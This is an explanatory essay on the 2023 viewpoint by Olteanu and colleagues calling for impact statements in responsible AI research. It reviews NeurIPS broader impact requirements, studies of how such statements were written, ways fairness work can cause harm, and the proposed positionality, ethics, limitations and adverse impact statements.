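# Alexandra Olteanu and colleagues on impact statements for responsible AI research

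## Where impact statements came from and what the 2023 paper asked for

An impact statement is a passage in a research paper in which the authors describe how their work might affect people and society once others use it. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began requiring them in 2020. In November 2023, Alexandra Olteanu and Jina Suh of Microsoft Research, Michael Ekstrand of Drexel University and Carlos Castillo of ICREA and Pompeu Fabra University posted a short opinion article, *Responsible AI Research Needs Impact Statements Too*, on the preprint server arXiv. They argue that research in their own field, the ethics of AI, can have unintended, harmful consequences like any other research, and that its authors should describe those consequences in their papers.

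Olteanu and colleagues use "responsible AI" as an umbrella term for work on responsible, ethical or trustworthy AI and computing, ethics in AI, and related topics. A fairness algorithm, an audit of a search engine and an ethics toolkit for engineers would all count. Such work can make existing harms worse, for instance by relying on a narrow notion of fairness. But Olteanu and colleagues write that people often assume it is inherently beneficial, and that researchers who share this belief can fail to look for harm at all.

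### The proposal to use peer review

The demand for impact statements goes back to a 2018 blog post from the Future of Computing Academy, a group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing. In the post, later released as the preprint *It's Time to Do Something* (2021), Hecht, Wilcox and ten colleagues compared computing research to a medical literature that reports the benefits of treatments but leaves out the side effects.

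As a remedy, they proposed that peer reviewers start requiring every paper or grant proposal to consider all "reasonable" broader impacts, bad as well as good, and to support the account with citations. As a first, lenient test of what is reasonable, they suggested that researchers address any harm relevant to their work that the media had reported on widely.

Hecht and colleagues argued that when work seemed likely to do more harm than good, the researchers should describe further technology or policy that could change that. If they could not, reviewers should be very critical of a grant proposal, but a conference should still publish a paper. Researchers who kept choosing antisocial projects should themselves, they thought, find it harder to get a job, tenure or promotion, much as plagiarists do.

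They foresaw the complaint that nobody can predict how others will use a technology, and answered that researchers already make such predictions when they advertise benefits. They also foresaw boilerplate statements, but thought even those were better than none. One of their worked examples comes close to the 2023 paper's argument. A device that lets disabled people do alone what they once needed a helper for makes support cheaper and easier to get, but the helper may lose a job and the user may lose some company. The original proposal held that the inventor should disclose these drawbacks, since good intentions did not exempt anyone from doing so.

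### What NeurIPS authors wrote

NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) adopted a version of the idea for 2020. Every paper needed a broader impact statement on its ethical aspects and future societal consequences, positive and negative, which did not count towards the page limit. Researchers submitting theoretical work could write that they foresaw no societal consequence. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, point out that the organisers were unclear about how the statement could affect acceptance. Their answers to authors' questions ruled out rejection on the statement alone, while the call for papers allowed rejection on ethical grounds. Reviewers could also flag papers for ethical concerns, and thirteen flagged papers with strong technical reviews went to ethics advisers.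 The conference rejected four of these and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise the statement or remove a problematic dataset.

Those figures appear in Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, which also discusses the possible benefits and risks of such a rule. Because researchers know their methods well, they might spot applications and technical risks early, which would give policymakers and other researchers time to act. Writing the statements might make authors reflect, and the statements might collectively show where the field agrees about risks. But Prunkl and colleagues feared that the rule could lead to poor or biased statements, trivialised ethics, resentment among researchers, false reassurance and polarisation. They also feared it could unintentionally suggest that ethics is an afterthought or a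 matter for individual researchers alone.

These fears had a precedent. A British research funder had asked nanoscientists applying for grants to list the environmental, health, societal and ethical risks of their projects. Very few applicants addressed environmental impacts, none addressed future societal ones, and most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety. In interviews, they said they lacked guidance and felt unqualified. The applicants who went further had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

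Olteanu was among the first to read the impact statements that NeurIPS authors wrote. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford, 2020) examined 35 accepted papers already online as preprints. Its central idea comes from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who used "failures of imagination" for forecasts too simple to capture the complexity of what happens. Some NeurIPS authors blamed any future harm on malicious users or careless engineers. Others mistook adoption of their method for a benefit, or considered only harm to a company or mass disaster. Many assumed that a general-purpose algorithm is neutral. Boyarskaya and colleagues counter with the example of sentiment classifiers, which developers built to assess product reviews and others later used to predict suicidal intent.

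They think a longer checklist would not fix this, because checklists are general and harms depend on context. They want researchers to ask who might be affected and how much control those people have, and to seek the views of those people. This includes people who never use the system, such as an academic whom students rate on a website. One theme in their table, fairness papers that failed to acknowledge limitations or possible negative effects, is particularly relevant to the later viewpoint. The table gives themes and quotations without frequencies, so it shows that these habits existed but not how common they were.

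Nanayakkara and colleagues put the 1,899 papers of the 2020 pre-proceedings in random order and coded their impact statements by theme until new statements added little, which happened at 300. The most common topic they tabulated was efficiency (30% of statements), followed by bias or fairness (24%), robustness and reliability (21%), and privacy (19%). The environment appeared in 10% and employment in 6%. Authors often presented efficiency as good in itself without connecting it to any effect on society, and it was not always clear whether by "bias" they meant discrimination or a statistical property. Nearly two thirds of the statements mentioned someone who might be affected, though often only by naming a domain such as healthcare. Some authors listed only benefits, and a few declared that their work had no negative impact.

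Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements of all 1,898 papers in the final proceedings. The mean length was 169 words and the median 138. The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3. About 10% of papers in effect opted out, with a phrase such as "not applicable". Among theory papers the rate was 25%, so three quarters of the authors whom the rules most clearly excused still wrote something. To gauge tone, the team counted synonyms for "positive", which occurred 4.6 times per statement on average, and for "negative", which occurred 3.6 times. Synonyms for "strength" averaged 1.3 and those for "limitation" 0.6. The team calls this method a crude proxy, since an author can describe a benefit without using any of these words, but the results agree with what Nanayakkara and colleagues found by reading.

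Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault surveyed 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted to the conference. The great majority of the authors among them had spent less than two hours on the statement. Ashurst and colleagues conclude that the rule prompted some reflection but also produced the poor quality and trivialisation that Prunkl and colleagues had feared. They blame weak incentives and limited guidance, and say one year is too short to judge the idea.

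NeurIPS required impact statements for only one year. In 2021 it replaced them with a paper checklist of questions about good research practice, including whether the authors had discussed potential negative societal impacts. The organisers explained that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. They also began to count any discussion of impact towards the page limit, but allowed one extra page for this and other new requirements.

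In 2022, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues studied the result in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*. They searched the papers and appendices for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a statement in 768 papers, or 32.9%. A year earlier, every accepted paper had to include one. The drop is the best evidence from this period that requiring statements produces more of them than encouraging them does, although the change in page limits happened at the same time and may account for part of the drop.

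The team then coded a random sample of 231 of the 768 statements. The organisers had asked for negative impacts, yet 36% of the statements discussed positive ones, some of them exclusively. Authors pointed to malicious users in 14% of the statements and to use outside the intended setting in 18%. Only 11% proposed any way to reduce a harm, and 2.2% (five papers) had put one into practice. Authors commonly left this responsibility to practitioners, their subfield or future work.

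Outside reviewers were somewhat better at getting authors to engage. Liu and colleagues read the 96 public ethics reviews, which covered 50 papers. About 70% raised issues requiring ethical judgement, such as discrimination, surveillance or the use of a discredited dataset, and 22% raised policy issues, such as missing approval for research on human subjects. Reviewers asked for additions to the paper in two thirds of the reviews and for removals in 6%. Authors who replied were always open to at least some of the suggestions. But they had an incentive to be agreeable while a decision was pending, and the reviews of another 215 papers, all rejected, are not public.

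### What the conferences ask for in 2026

NeurIPS has kept its 2021 arrangement. The checklist is compulsory, but authors do not need a section called "broader impacts" (NeurIPS, 2026). They should still consider negative societal impacts, and may discuss them anywhere in the paper within the page limit. In its guidance for the evaluations and datasets track, NeurIPS reminds reviewers that answering "no" to some questions is typically not grounds for rejection, and that authors should be rewarded for being open about potential harm.

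The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) allows more space. In 2026 it limits the main text to eight pages but sets no limit on the impact statement. Under ICML's *Research Ethics* policy, authors whose methods, applications or data carry direct risks must make a reasonable effort to identify and discuss those risks. The organisers also strongly encourage them to propose mitigations.

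The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) encourages, but does not require, an ethics statement from authors who think their paper raises questions under its code of ethics. In 2026 the statement could fill up to one page outside the page limit, and the 2027 rules keep it optional. ICLR's organisers do make disclosure compulsory when they consider it important enough, since they require every author to include a section on how they used AI in the work.

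In language research, ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing system behind most conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), asks authors to complete a checklist based largely on the 2021 NeurIPS list and to discuss in the paper its limitations and any potential societal impact, good or bad. Authors used to fill in the checklist for reviewers only. Since the 2025 meeting of EMNLP, a large conference in this family, the organisers have printed the completed checklist as an appendix to each accepted paper. ACL Rolling Review announced the change in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025).

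### The gap at responsible AI's own conferences

The rules were already this uneven when Olteanu and colleagues reviewed them in 2023. EMNLP, for example, had just made a discussion of limitations compulsory but left the broader impact statement optional. The four authors compared these rules with the calls for papers of four conferences where responsible AI researchers publish.

FAccT, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, referred authors to the ACM's code of ethics and asked them to follow the norms of ethical research. FORC, the Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing, encouraged authors to reflect on relevant guidelines. EAAMO, the ACM Conference on Equity and Access in Algorithms, Mechanisms, and Optimization, asked for a discussion of ethical impacts and precautions, including whether an institutional review board, the body that vets research on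 human subjects, had approved the study. Olteanu and colleagues found nothing on ethical considerations, limitations or impact in the call for AIES, the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, though they link to the 2022 call. None of the four conferences explicitly asked for reflections on adverse impact, although EAAMO's "ethical impacts" came close, and none offered guidance, a checklist or extra pages for such reflections.

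Olteanu and colleagues argue that responsible AI researchers should hold themselves at least to the standard they expect of everyone else. These researchers documented the harm that computing systems do, and their work led other conferences to ask authors to think about harm. They have no grounds to exempt themselves, because their own research also rests on unstated values and assumptions, and they suffer from the same failures of imagination.

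This argument works well against anyone who wants disclosure from other fields but not from responsible AI. It doesn't work against a reader who considers the NeurIPS statements a waste of time, since asking nobody for statements would be just as consistent. It is also somewhat unclear which standard responsible AI should match. In 2023, parity with ICLR would have meant an optional paragraph, and parity with NeurIPS a checklist. Olteanu and colleagues ask that responsible AI papers go "one step beyond" other communities by including a positionality statement (an account of how the authors' background and aims shaped the work) as well as ethical considerations, limitations and adverse impacts. The ACL conferences already asked for something like the last three, but the positionality statement needs a justification other than consistency with other fields.

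Olteanu and colleagues also give no count for their claim that "many papers" on responsible AI contain no reflection on adverse impacts. For the related point that researchers take such work to be inherently beneficial, they cite Boyarskaya and colleagues, who make a remark about fairness papers but give no number either. The nearest available figures come from Ashurst and colleagues, who found 77 NeurIPS papers from 2020 whose main subject was the social aspects of machine learning. Only 1% of these opted out of the broader impact statement, the lowest rate of any subject area, and their statements were the longest, at 211 words on average. Those statements may have dwelt on benefits, and 77 papers at one conference cannot represent FAccT or AIES. Still, researchers close to responsible AI wrote statements readily once a conference required them. If their papers elsewhere lacked statements,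 the reason is more likely that no rule required them than that the researchers were unwilling, which supports a requirement whatever the true count is.

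## How responsible AI research can do harm

Olteanu and colleagues support their claim about harm with a series of examples, most no longer than a sentence and a citation. The works they cite include a satire, several essays, interview studies and a count of conference papers, so some examples are much stronger evidence than others. The research also plays a different role in each example. A method can directly make people worse off, or someone can misuse a sound method. Research can also fail to fix an existing problem, which harms nobody unless the research drew attention or money away from something better.

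The table lists the ways in which harm could arise, with a question that authors can ask about their own work.

| How the harm could arise | A question for authors |
|---|---|
| A fairness or transparency result makes a harmful system look acceptable | If this system treated every group alike, should anyone use it? |
| A correction achieves equality by making results worse | Whose results changed, and in which direction? |
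| Researchers take for granted that the system works | What evidence is there that it does its job, and what would happen without it? |
| A method or toolkit does not fit the place where people use it | Who will have the authority, time and training to act on the results? |
| The work falls on people with little protection | Who will do the checking, and what could it cost them? |
| The research draws on a narrow set of people | Whose data and priorities did we use, and whose did we leave out? |

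### Making a harmful system look acceptable

*A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) describes a fictional company that turns elderly people into food. An algorithm picks out people over 60 with few social contacts, and drones collect them. The company asks the researchers who narrate the paper to calm the public's worries. They do so by making the system fair, accountable and transparent, the three values in FAccT's name.

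At first the algorithm selects 44.6% of white cisgender men but only 7.8% of Hawaiian and Pacific Islander cisgender women. The company's engineers then add data on 3,000 more people. The rate for white cisgender men stays at 44.6%, the rate for Hawaiian and Pacific Islander cisgender women rises to 48.6%, and the rate for every other group is now between 41% and 57%. The selection is fairer across groups because the company kills more people. For accountability, victims get ten seconds to object and relatives get 30 days to appeal. For transparency, the drone lists the variables behind its decision.

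The satire makes the logical point that a system can meet all three standards and still be monstrous, because none of them concerns whether the system should exist. It is not evidence that real researchers have helped a real company in this way. *Slurry-as-a-Service* (2026) extends the satire to pluralistic alignment, the effort to make language models reflect the values of different groups. It presents a model that lets each society choose whom to mulch, because some may prefer to mulch women or immigrants.

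Bennett and Keyes (2019), in *What is the Point of Fairness?*, make a similar argument about real technology. Some researchers have built computer vision systems to diagnose autism from children's facial expressions and repetitive behaviour. Past diagnoses are biased by gender and ethnicity, so a system that learns from them may miss the same children that doctors missed. The usual fairness remedy is to collect more varied data, but Bennett and Keyes argue that even a system that was equally accurate for every group would strengthen psychiatrists' control over who counts as autistic. They also doubt that an earlier diagnosis is always good for a child, because the label can lead to harmful behavioural therapies.

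Their second case is software that describes the world to blind people. Such software often fails to recognise household objects common in poorer or non-Western homes. Fixing this would make it fairer, but Bennett and Keyes worry that its usefulness to blind people could then help justify using the same technology for surveillance.

They give no outcome data for either case, and they concede that applying a fairness principle is better than doing nothing. A girl whose autism would otherwise go unnoticed might well benefit from the fairer tool. Their argument is strongest as a warning about what a fairness analysis leaves out.

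### Making results equal by making them worse

Real fairness work has a milder version of the mulching company's solution. A rule requiring equal rates can be met by raising the lower rate or reducing the higher one.

Suppose a screening model finds 90 of 100 cases of a disease in one group and 70 of 100 in another, and the hospital decides that it must find the same share in both. Its engineers cannot easily improve the second figure, so they make the model less sensitive for the first group until it finds only 70 cases there too. This closes the gap, which would look like a complete success to anyone who checked nothing else, but the model now misses 60 of the 200 sick people instead of 40, and no sick person in either group benefits. Some healthy people in the first group might avoid a false alarm, but that was not the purpose of the rule.

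Mittelstadt and colleagues, in a 2023 law review article, called this "levelling down", where the better-off lose and the worse-off do not gain. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) found that a fairness correction can make predictions less accurate even for the worst-served subgroup. The experiments used the American Community Survey, a large household survey, for four prediction tasks, such as predicting income or employment. One of the corrections tested sets a separate decision threshold for each group to make true and false positive rates as equal as possible across groups. It narrowed the gap in error rates between subgroups defined by race and sex by 8.7 percentage points, but accuracy fell by 13.3 points both in the whole population and in the worst-served subgroup. On a measure that gives positive and negative cases equal weight,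 the losses were smaller, at 5.7 points for the population and 3.2 for the worst-served subgroup.

The correction did not clearly move harm onto smaller subgroups. In 94.2% of the cases where it narrowed a gap by race or by sex, either the gap between subgroups defined by both race and sex widened or the worst-served subgroup lost accuracy. But the same pattern appeared 55.0% of the time between two runs of the uncorrected model with different random seeds, and Tomar found no subgroup that lost more accuracy than the population did by a margin that random variation could not explain. The correction did change which subgroup was worst served about 15 percentage points more often than a rerun did.

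This result comes closer than any other evidence here to measuring damage done by a responsible AI method. It is still a benchmark result, so nobody lost a job or a benefit. A careful auditor would also rarely have chosen the correction, because only 1.7% of its apparent improvements kept overall accuracy within one point of the uncorrected model's. Another fairness method in the same test, which reweights training examples, barely changed accuracy. The fault therefore lies with a particular technique and with reports that omit the resulting loss of accuracy.

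### Assuming that the system works

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that researchers who study the ethics of an AI system often don't first ask whether it works. Fairness researchers commonly look for a balance between accuracy and fairness, which assumes that the original model was accurate in a way that matters. Auditors of hiring software mainly check that it selects people from protected groups at least four fifths as often as others, a test that software picking applicants at random would tend to pass. They rarely mention whether the software identifies good employees.

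To show how often this presumption fails, the team used a database of AI controversies that journalists had helped to compile. From more than 800 entries, they kept 283, dated 2012 to 2021, in which a failure of the technology had caused the reported harm. Some systems were built for impossible tasks. Others had engineering faults, broke down after release or lacked the abilities their sellers advertised. In Michigan, an algorithm falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment fraud, and one of the people accused had to file for bankruptcy. Idaho cut disability assistance using a formula whose developers had thrown out two thirds of their records because of errors.

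These harms were serious, but they came from faulty products rather than from research on fairness. The figure of 283 does not show how common such failures are, because the team selected cases in which something had gone wrong. The link between the cases and responsible AI is the claim that researchers and auditors were looking at the wrong thing. This claim is plausible but hard to test.

In 2020, researchers at Harrisburg University announced a paper on inferring criminality from a person's face "with no racial bias". Critics replied in an open letter that the only plausible link between appearance and crime comes from bias in the category of criminality itself. The researchers had used a claim about fairness to recommend a system that could not work, much as the narrators of the mulching satire do. Widespread criticism followed, and Raji and colleagues mention no police force that used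 the system.

Olteanu and colleagues discuss a related assumption, that AI systems are inevitable. A researcher who believes this will ask how to improve a system but not whether a solution without AI would be enough.

### Methods that do not fit their setting

A system that works can still harm people who have no way to get its mistakes corrected. In *CounterFAccTual*, Gansky and McDonald (2022) criticise the hope that better documentation, such as a standard information sheet for every dataset, will make AI more just. For that to happen, developers would have to be free to put ethics before profit, and the documents would have to stay with data and models as companies passed them along. People would also have to know which system had harmed them and have a working court or regulator to complain to. Gansky and McDonald argue that these conditions do not hold. Their boldest claim, which they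 support only by argument, is that researchers who concentrate on design weaken the institutions that could put things right.

Their reasoning also counts against the impact statements that Olteanu and colleagues propose. An impact statement is one more document that researchers write before anyone uses their work, and it gives people harmed by that work no new way to seek redress.

*Seeing Like a Toolkit* (Wong, Madaio and Merrill, 2022) studied 27 AI ethics toolkits, chosen from 57 for variety. Many of the toolkits' designers called for discussion with a wide range of people, yet the toolkits mostly contained technical tasks for individual engineers. Few offered advice on involving outsiders or dealing with power inside a company. Wong and colleagues analysed the toolkits but did not watch anyone use them. An engineer with an incomplete toolkit may still do better than an engineer with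 none.

Misuse is more worrying, and the evidence about it is more recent. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. In one of these, *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2023), many practitioners applied every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then tried to justify the model as fair with the metrics they had picked. In another study, participants tried to remove bias by deleting the column for sex, although other columns can reveal the same information. In a third, data scientists trusted charts they did not fully understand and explained away suspicious behaviour by the model. Misused in these ways, a toolkit can leave a company worse off, because a team without one might at least know that it had not checked.

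The same review found that few practitioners had heard of fairness toolkits before 2022. Since 2023, many have used them in their daily work, and they say the toolkits make it easier to get started. But 106 of the 161 studies relied on interviews, and only two ran controlled experiments. The literature therefore provides much better evidence of what practitioners say about toolkits than of whether toolkits have made products less harmful.

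### The cost to the people who do the work

Every recommendation to audit a system or review its ethics creates work for someone. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies. Product teams were usually friendly, but their managers cared most about launch dates and measurable targets. Constant reorganisation broke up the relationships ethics workers depended on, and one intern had three bosses in three months. One man had started the AI ethics work at his company but left because he expected to become a whistleblower without any protection. Many participants said that people from marginalised groups faced more of this pressure, and one woman of colour said they were also the most committed to the work.

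The team contacted more than 150 people, but many refused, some because of non-disclosure agreements, so the interviews cannot establish how common these experiences are. The interviews do describe harm to real people, though those people's employers bear most of the blame. Olteanu and colleagues also cite a 2023 study of software engineers, by David Gray Widder and colleagues, on the psychological toll of raising concerns.

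In another of their examples, the harm is more closely tied to research. Authors who ask crowdworkers to label harmful content expose those workers to it. If the authors then recommend the method, other teams may expose many more people.

Conditions in industry have improved somewhat since these interviews. Deng and colleagues find that companies have increasingly created specialist roles for work that once depended on individual enthusiasts. But more than 120 of their 161 studies mention that companies often give responsible AI lower priority than other AI development.

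### Whose problems count

Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues (2023) collected 416 papers published at FAccT between 2018 and 2022 for *WEIRD FAccTs* and analysed the 128 that used data about people from identifiable countries. In 84% of these papers, all the participants came from Western countries, and in 63% they all came from the United States. An earlier study found a Western share of 73% at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. FAccT researchers often reused the same American datasets, while those who ran their own interviews or surveys had more varied participants.

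Septiandri and colleagues give an example from smartphone design, taken from earlier research. Designers who assume that every phone has one user offer a screen lock to protect privacy. But in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, some people, especially women, cannot easily refuse to share their phone. A lock does little for them, while private browsing or an easy way to delete things might help. A fairness method could go wrong in the same way if its designers considered only American users, but the count of papers does not measure how often this happens.

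The choice of topics is narrow too. In *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) found that quantitative work on fairness took up an outsized share of the conference from 2018 to 2021, at the expense of AI policy and governance. They also sent a survey to 918 people in the community, but only 60 replied, so the results are only suggestive. Of the 54 who described their politics, 67% chose "liberal" and none chose conservative or libertarian.

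Experts and the public may also want different things. Deng and colleagues summarise a 2022 survey, co-written by Olteanu, in which AI practitioners were more likely to put fairness ahead of performance, while the American public leaned towards safety and privacy. Research on industry practice also largely leaves out people in Asia, who took part in only nine of the 161 studies in the review.

A narrow research agenda does harm mostly by giving some people's problems less attention than they deserve. Whether that counts as an adverse impact depends on what the researchers would otherwise have studied, which is rarely possible to know.

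### From possible harm to actual harm

Olteanu and colleagues write that examples of how responsible AI research can lead to harm "abound". None of the cited studies described above shows that a piece of research actually left people worse off, because none compares what happened to them with what would have happened without it. Tomar does compare results with and without a fairness correction, but only for a model's predictions, and the work appeared after the viewpoint.

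An adverse impact statement does not need such strong evidence, because it describes what might happen. A believable account of how the harm would come about is enough to justify a few sentences, and most of the examples supply one. The examples are weaker evidence that the field has already done widespread damage, which would justify a much stronger remedy than a paragraph in a paper.

Whether research causes harm or fails to prevent it also affects whether authors should put a concern under limitations or adverse impacts. For example, a toolkit's lack of advice on company politics is a limitation, but the false confidence its metrics can give is an adverse impact.

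## Writing the four statements

Olteanu and colleagues ask for four separate statements because authors tend to mix up different concerns. Many researchers confuse protecting a study's participants with protecting the people its results may later affect. Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan interviewed 25 computing researchers with industry experience for *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (2025), and 23 of them made this mistake, including some who work on responsible AI.

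Suppose a team wants to train a program to recognise hateful posts. It pays 200 crowd workers, people who do small online tasks for a fee, to label thousands of examples, and then publishes the method. In one sentence, Olteanu and colleagues use a similar study to distinguish ethical considerations from adverse impacts. The table extends their example to all four statements, using invented details.

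| Statement | What authors describe | What the team might write |
|---|---|---|
| Positionality | How their background, experience and goals shaped the work | We are machine learning researchers who want to improve automatic moderation. None of us has labelled hateful posts for a living. |
| Ethical considerations | Concerns they met and dealt with during the research | Workers read threats and slurs. We described the posts before workers accepted the task, and we paid the nine who stopped early. |
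| Limitations | What their data, methods and framing cannot show | All our workers live in the United States, and our warning may have put off the people whom such posts upset most. |
| Adverse impacts | Harm that could follow once others use the work | Other teams may copy our method without the warning or the pay. Platforms may use our program to delete harmless posts that our workers misread. |

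### Positionality

Researchers writing a positionality statement don't have to reveal their gender, ethnicity or other personal characteristics. They can instead describe the perspective from which they approached the problem. Those who believe their worldview didn't influence their work can say so, although Olteanu and colleagues regard that as a position too.

A positionality statement helps with the adverse impact statement because authors' backgrounds give clues to what they may have overlooked. For *Locating Risk* (2025), Qian, Shaw and colleagues interviewed 23 people who design crowd-work tasks with disturbing content. One assumed that most crowd workers were used to such material from browsing the internet. Another reviewed the content with colleagues first, because some workers might tolerate much less. A team that has never done the labelling could easily make the same assumption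 as the first designer, and would then underestimate the harm that others might do by copying its method.

Olteanu and colleagues concede that positionality statements also carry risks. Readers may judge a paper differently if they learn that its authors belong to a marginalised group, or if they assume that the authors do not. They may also treat one author as the voice of a whole group. Where reviewers are not supposed to know who wrote a paper, mentioning an unusual background can identify the author. Olteanu and colleagues leave it to conferences to reconcile the statements with their anonymity rules. A conference could collect the statements after acceptance, but then reviewers could not use them.

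### Ethical considerations

In one of the statements, authors describe the ethical concerns that came up during their research and how they dealt with them. The concerns may involve the people who produced the data or appear in it, the study's participants, the researchers, or people the study left out. Authors can report that an institutional review board approved the work and say which concerns the review covered, but Olteanu and colleagues advise against reporting only this.

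All seven academics in *Locating Risk* said their boards had exempted their crowd-work studies from the stricter rules for research on human subjects. A sentence reporting the exemption would not tell readers how the team treated its workers, which varied a great deal. One designer warned only of "sensitive or controversial material". Another let workers leave at any time but did not pay those who did. A third stopped asking for feedback, believing that workers would exaggerate their complaints, while a fourth learned from feedback that a worker blamed the task for post-traumatic stress disorder. These are people's own accounts, and 22 of the 23 designers were in the United States, so the study shows what can go wrong but not how often. It suggests that a useful statement would include the wording of the warning, the pay for people who stopped early, and the number who stopped or complained.

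Good warnings are hard to write. For *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025), Qian, Suh and colleagues worked through possible designs with 15 task designers, 11 crowd workers and three representatives of crowd-work platforms. The workers wanted clear, specific warnings, but designers worried that details would put people off. Some designers in *Locating Risk* also thought a warning could bias the answers, but one had received short, vague answers after failing to warn workers properly. Jina Suh, who co-wrote the 2023 viewpoint, worked on both studies.

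Olteanu and colleagues do not say what authors with no ethical concerns should write, perhaps because they hold that responsible AI work always centres on people. Someone with a purely mathematical result could still reasonably report that the research involved no participants or personal data.

### Limitations

A discussion of limitations covers what a study cannot show. Authors can explain which assumptions they made and when these might fail, whom the data leave out, and whether they lacked access to participants or computing power. They can also discuss validity, such as whether the label "hateful" captures what they meant to measure. Olteanu and colleagues allow authors who see no limitations to say so, though few empirical studies could make that claim convincingly.

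A decision can create both an ethical concern and a limitation. The warning in the example protects workers, but if the people most sensitive to hateful posts stay away, the labels will reflect the judgement of those who remain. One designer in *Locating Risk* decided against limiting a task to workers who had opted in to sensitive content, because the study needed people who would react to such content. The team in the example would report the warning under ethical considerations and its effect on the labels under limitations.

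The limitation suggests an adverse impact. A program trained on labels from hardened workers may overlook posts that would distress other people, and a platform that relies on it would leave those posts online.

### Adverse impacts

An adverse impact statement covers harm that may occur after publication, when others use the work. Distress among the 200 workers belongs under ethical considerations, but this statement would include the possibility that other teams will expose thousands more. Olteanu and colleagues suggest that authors also consider how people might notice unintended consequences early and how anyone harmed could seek redress.

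Review boards rarely help with this part. Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan point out that boards deliberately exclude the risks that findings might pose to society, and that the law often requires them to. Under US federal rules, boards are not supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings.

The boundary is still a little unclear. Olteanu and colleagues put the well-being of people "expected to benefit or engage with the research outcomes" under ethical considerations, although research mostly affects those people after publication. A dataset raises the same difficulty, because the team decides during the study whether to release posts that could identify their writers, but the harm would come later. A workable rule is to sort concerns by when the harm would occur.

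Olteanu and colleagues offer no wording for authors who foresee no adverse impact, but ICML has a standard statement that the work may have many consequences for society, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". An author who names the harms considered and explains why they seem unlikely gives readers something they can check.

Olteanu and colleagues concede that the statements might merely repeat the values that already shape the field. They also want all four statements to centre on marginalised and vulnerable people. They consider this most urgent in what the political scientist Virginia Eubanks calls "low-rights" settings, where people such as prisoners, heavily policed communities, migrants and asylum seekers are less able to exercise their rights. Technology for police and courts prompted much of the early research on algorithmic fairness, so many authors in the field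 have reason to follow this advice.

Crowd workers are in a similar but weaker position. According to Qian, Suh and colleagues, they lack the employment rights and counselling that employed content moderators may have, and can do little after a task has harmed them. Putting marginalised people first can also mean asking more of them. One designer in *Locating Risk* chose not to screen workers, to include marginalised voices. That may produce better labels, but it can also mean paying members of a group to read attacks on that group.

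### Listing harms before looking for remedies

Olteanu and colleagues suggest that authors list possible harms before thinking about how to reduce them. Otherwise, authors may concentrate on the harms they know how to fix. The team in the example can easily write a better warning, so it might discuss warnings at length and forget the posts that platforms could wrongly delete.

They cite *AHA!* (2023), by Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, including Olteanu, for this advice. AHA!, short for "Anticipating Harms of AI", is a tool that generates examples of harm. Given a short description of a planned system, it uses a language model to suggest whom the system could affect, and lists these people in the rows of a table. The user chooses ways the system could go wrong, which form the columns. Each cell becomes a short unfinished story. In one, a hiring system wrongly rejects a qualified applicant,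 and the story stops where the applicant would explain the harm. Crowd workers and the language model GPT-3 then complete the stories.

Buçinca and colleagues tried this on hiring, lending, moderating content, monitoring employees' messages, and diagnosing disease. The model and 98 crowd workers wrote 4,113 endings, and the researchers rejected only 7% as nonsense or as not describing a harm. The kind of error often affected which harms the endings described. For example, more endings described harmful portrayals of groups when a moderation system missed toxic posts, and more described lost opportunities or resources when it flagged innocent ones. Describing an error as severe or repeated made no significant difference.

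The crowd workers and GPT-3 produced similar numbers of distinct harms, and together they produced more. For hiring, each source averaged about 11 types of harm per affected party, and the two together averaged 13.6. Buçinca and colleagues present this as a reason to use both. But the combined list drew on twice as many endings, and they did not check whether doubling the endings from one source would have worked as well. GPT-3 is also several generations old, so the comparison is weak evidence of what a current model would add.

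Nine responsible AI professionals, seven of them from one large technology company, then listed harms for a scenario before looking at the tool's list. All nine found plausible harms in it that they thought they would have missed. One had forgotten about content moderators, despite knowing how stressful their job is. Some wanted to give the tool to teams that did not know where to start, while others feared that teams would copy its answers without thinking. Several pointed out that someone would have to read all the examples. Buçinca and colleagues recommend the tool mainly as a check after people have made their own list.

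Every story starts with a system going wrong, so the tool is likely to miss the harm done by a system that works as intended but should not exist, like the one in the mulching satire. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which matters for responsible AI.

The study also does not test the advice for which Olteanu and colleagues cite it, because it did not compare people who listed harms first with people who considered harms and remedies together. Buçinca and colleagues give three arguments for separating the two steps. Research on brainstorming supports collecting many ideas before narrowing them down. Software should not decide which harms matter most, because that is a value judgement. And remedies require technical, organisational and legal knowledge that software cannot reliably supply. Only the first argument applies to an author writing without such a tool. The advice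 is sensible and takes little effort to follow, but the evidence for it is indirect.

Some later tools start from past events. *RiskLens* (2026) describes two: Farsight, which finds reports of AI incidents related to what a developer is building, and BLIP, which collects and summarises online articles about the undesirable consequences of technology.

### The viewpoint's own statements

Olteanu and colleagues end their paper with an adverse impact statement and a positionality statement, and call both imperfect examples.

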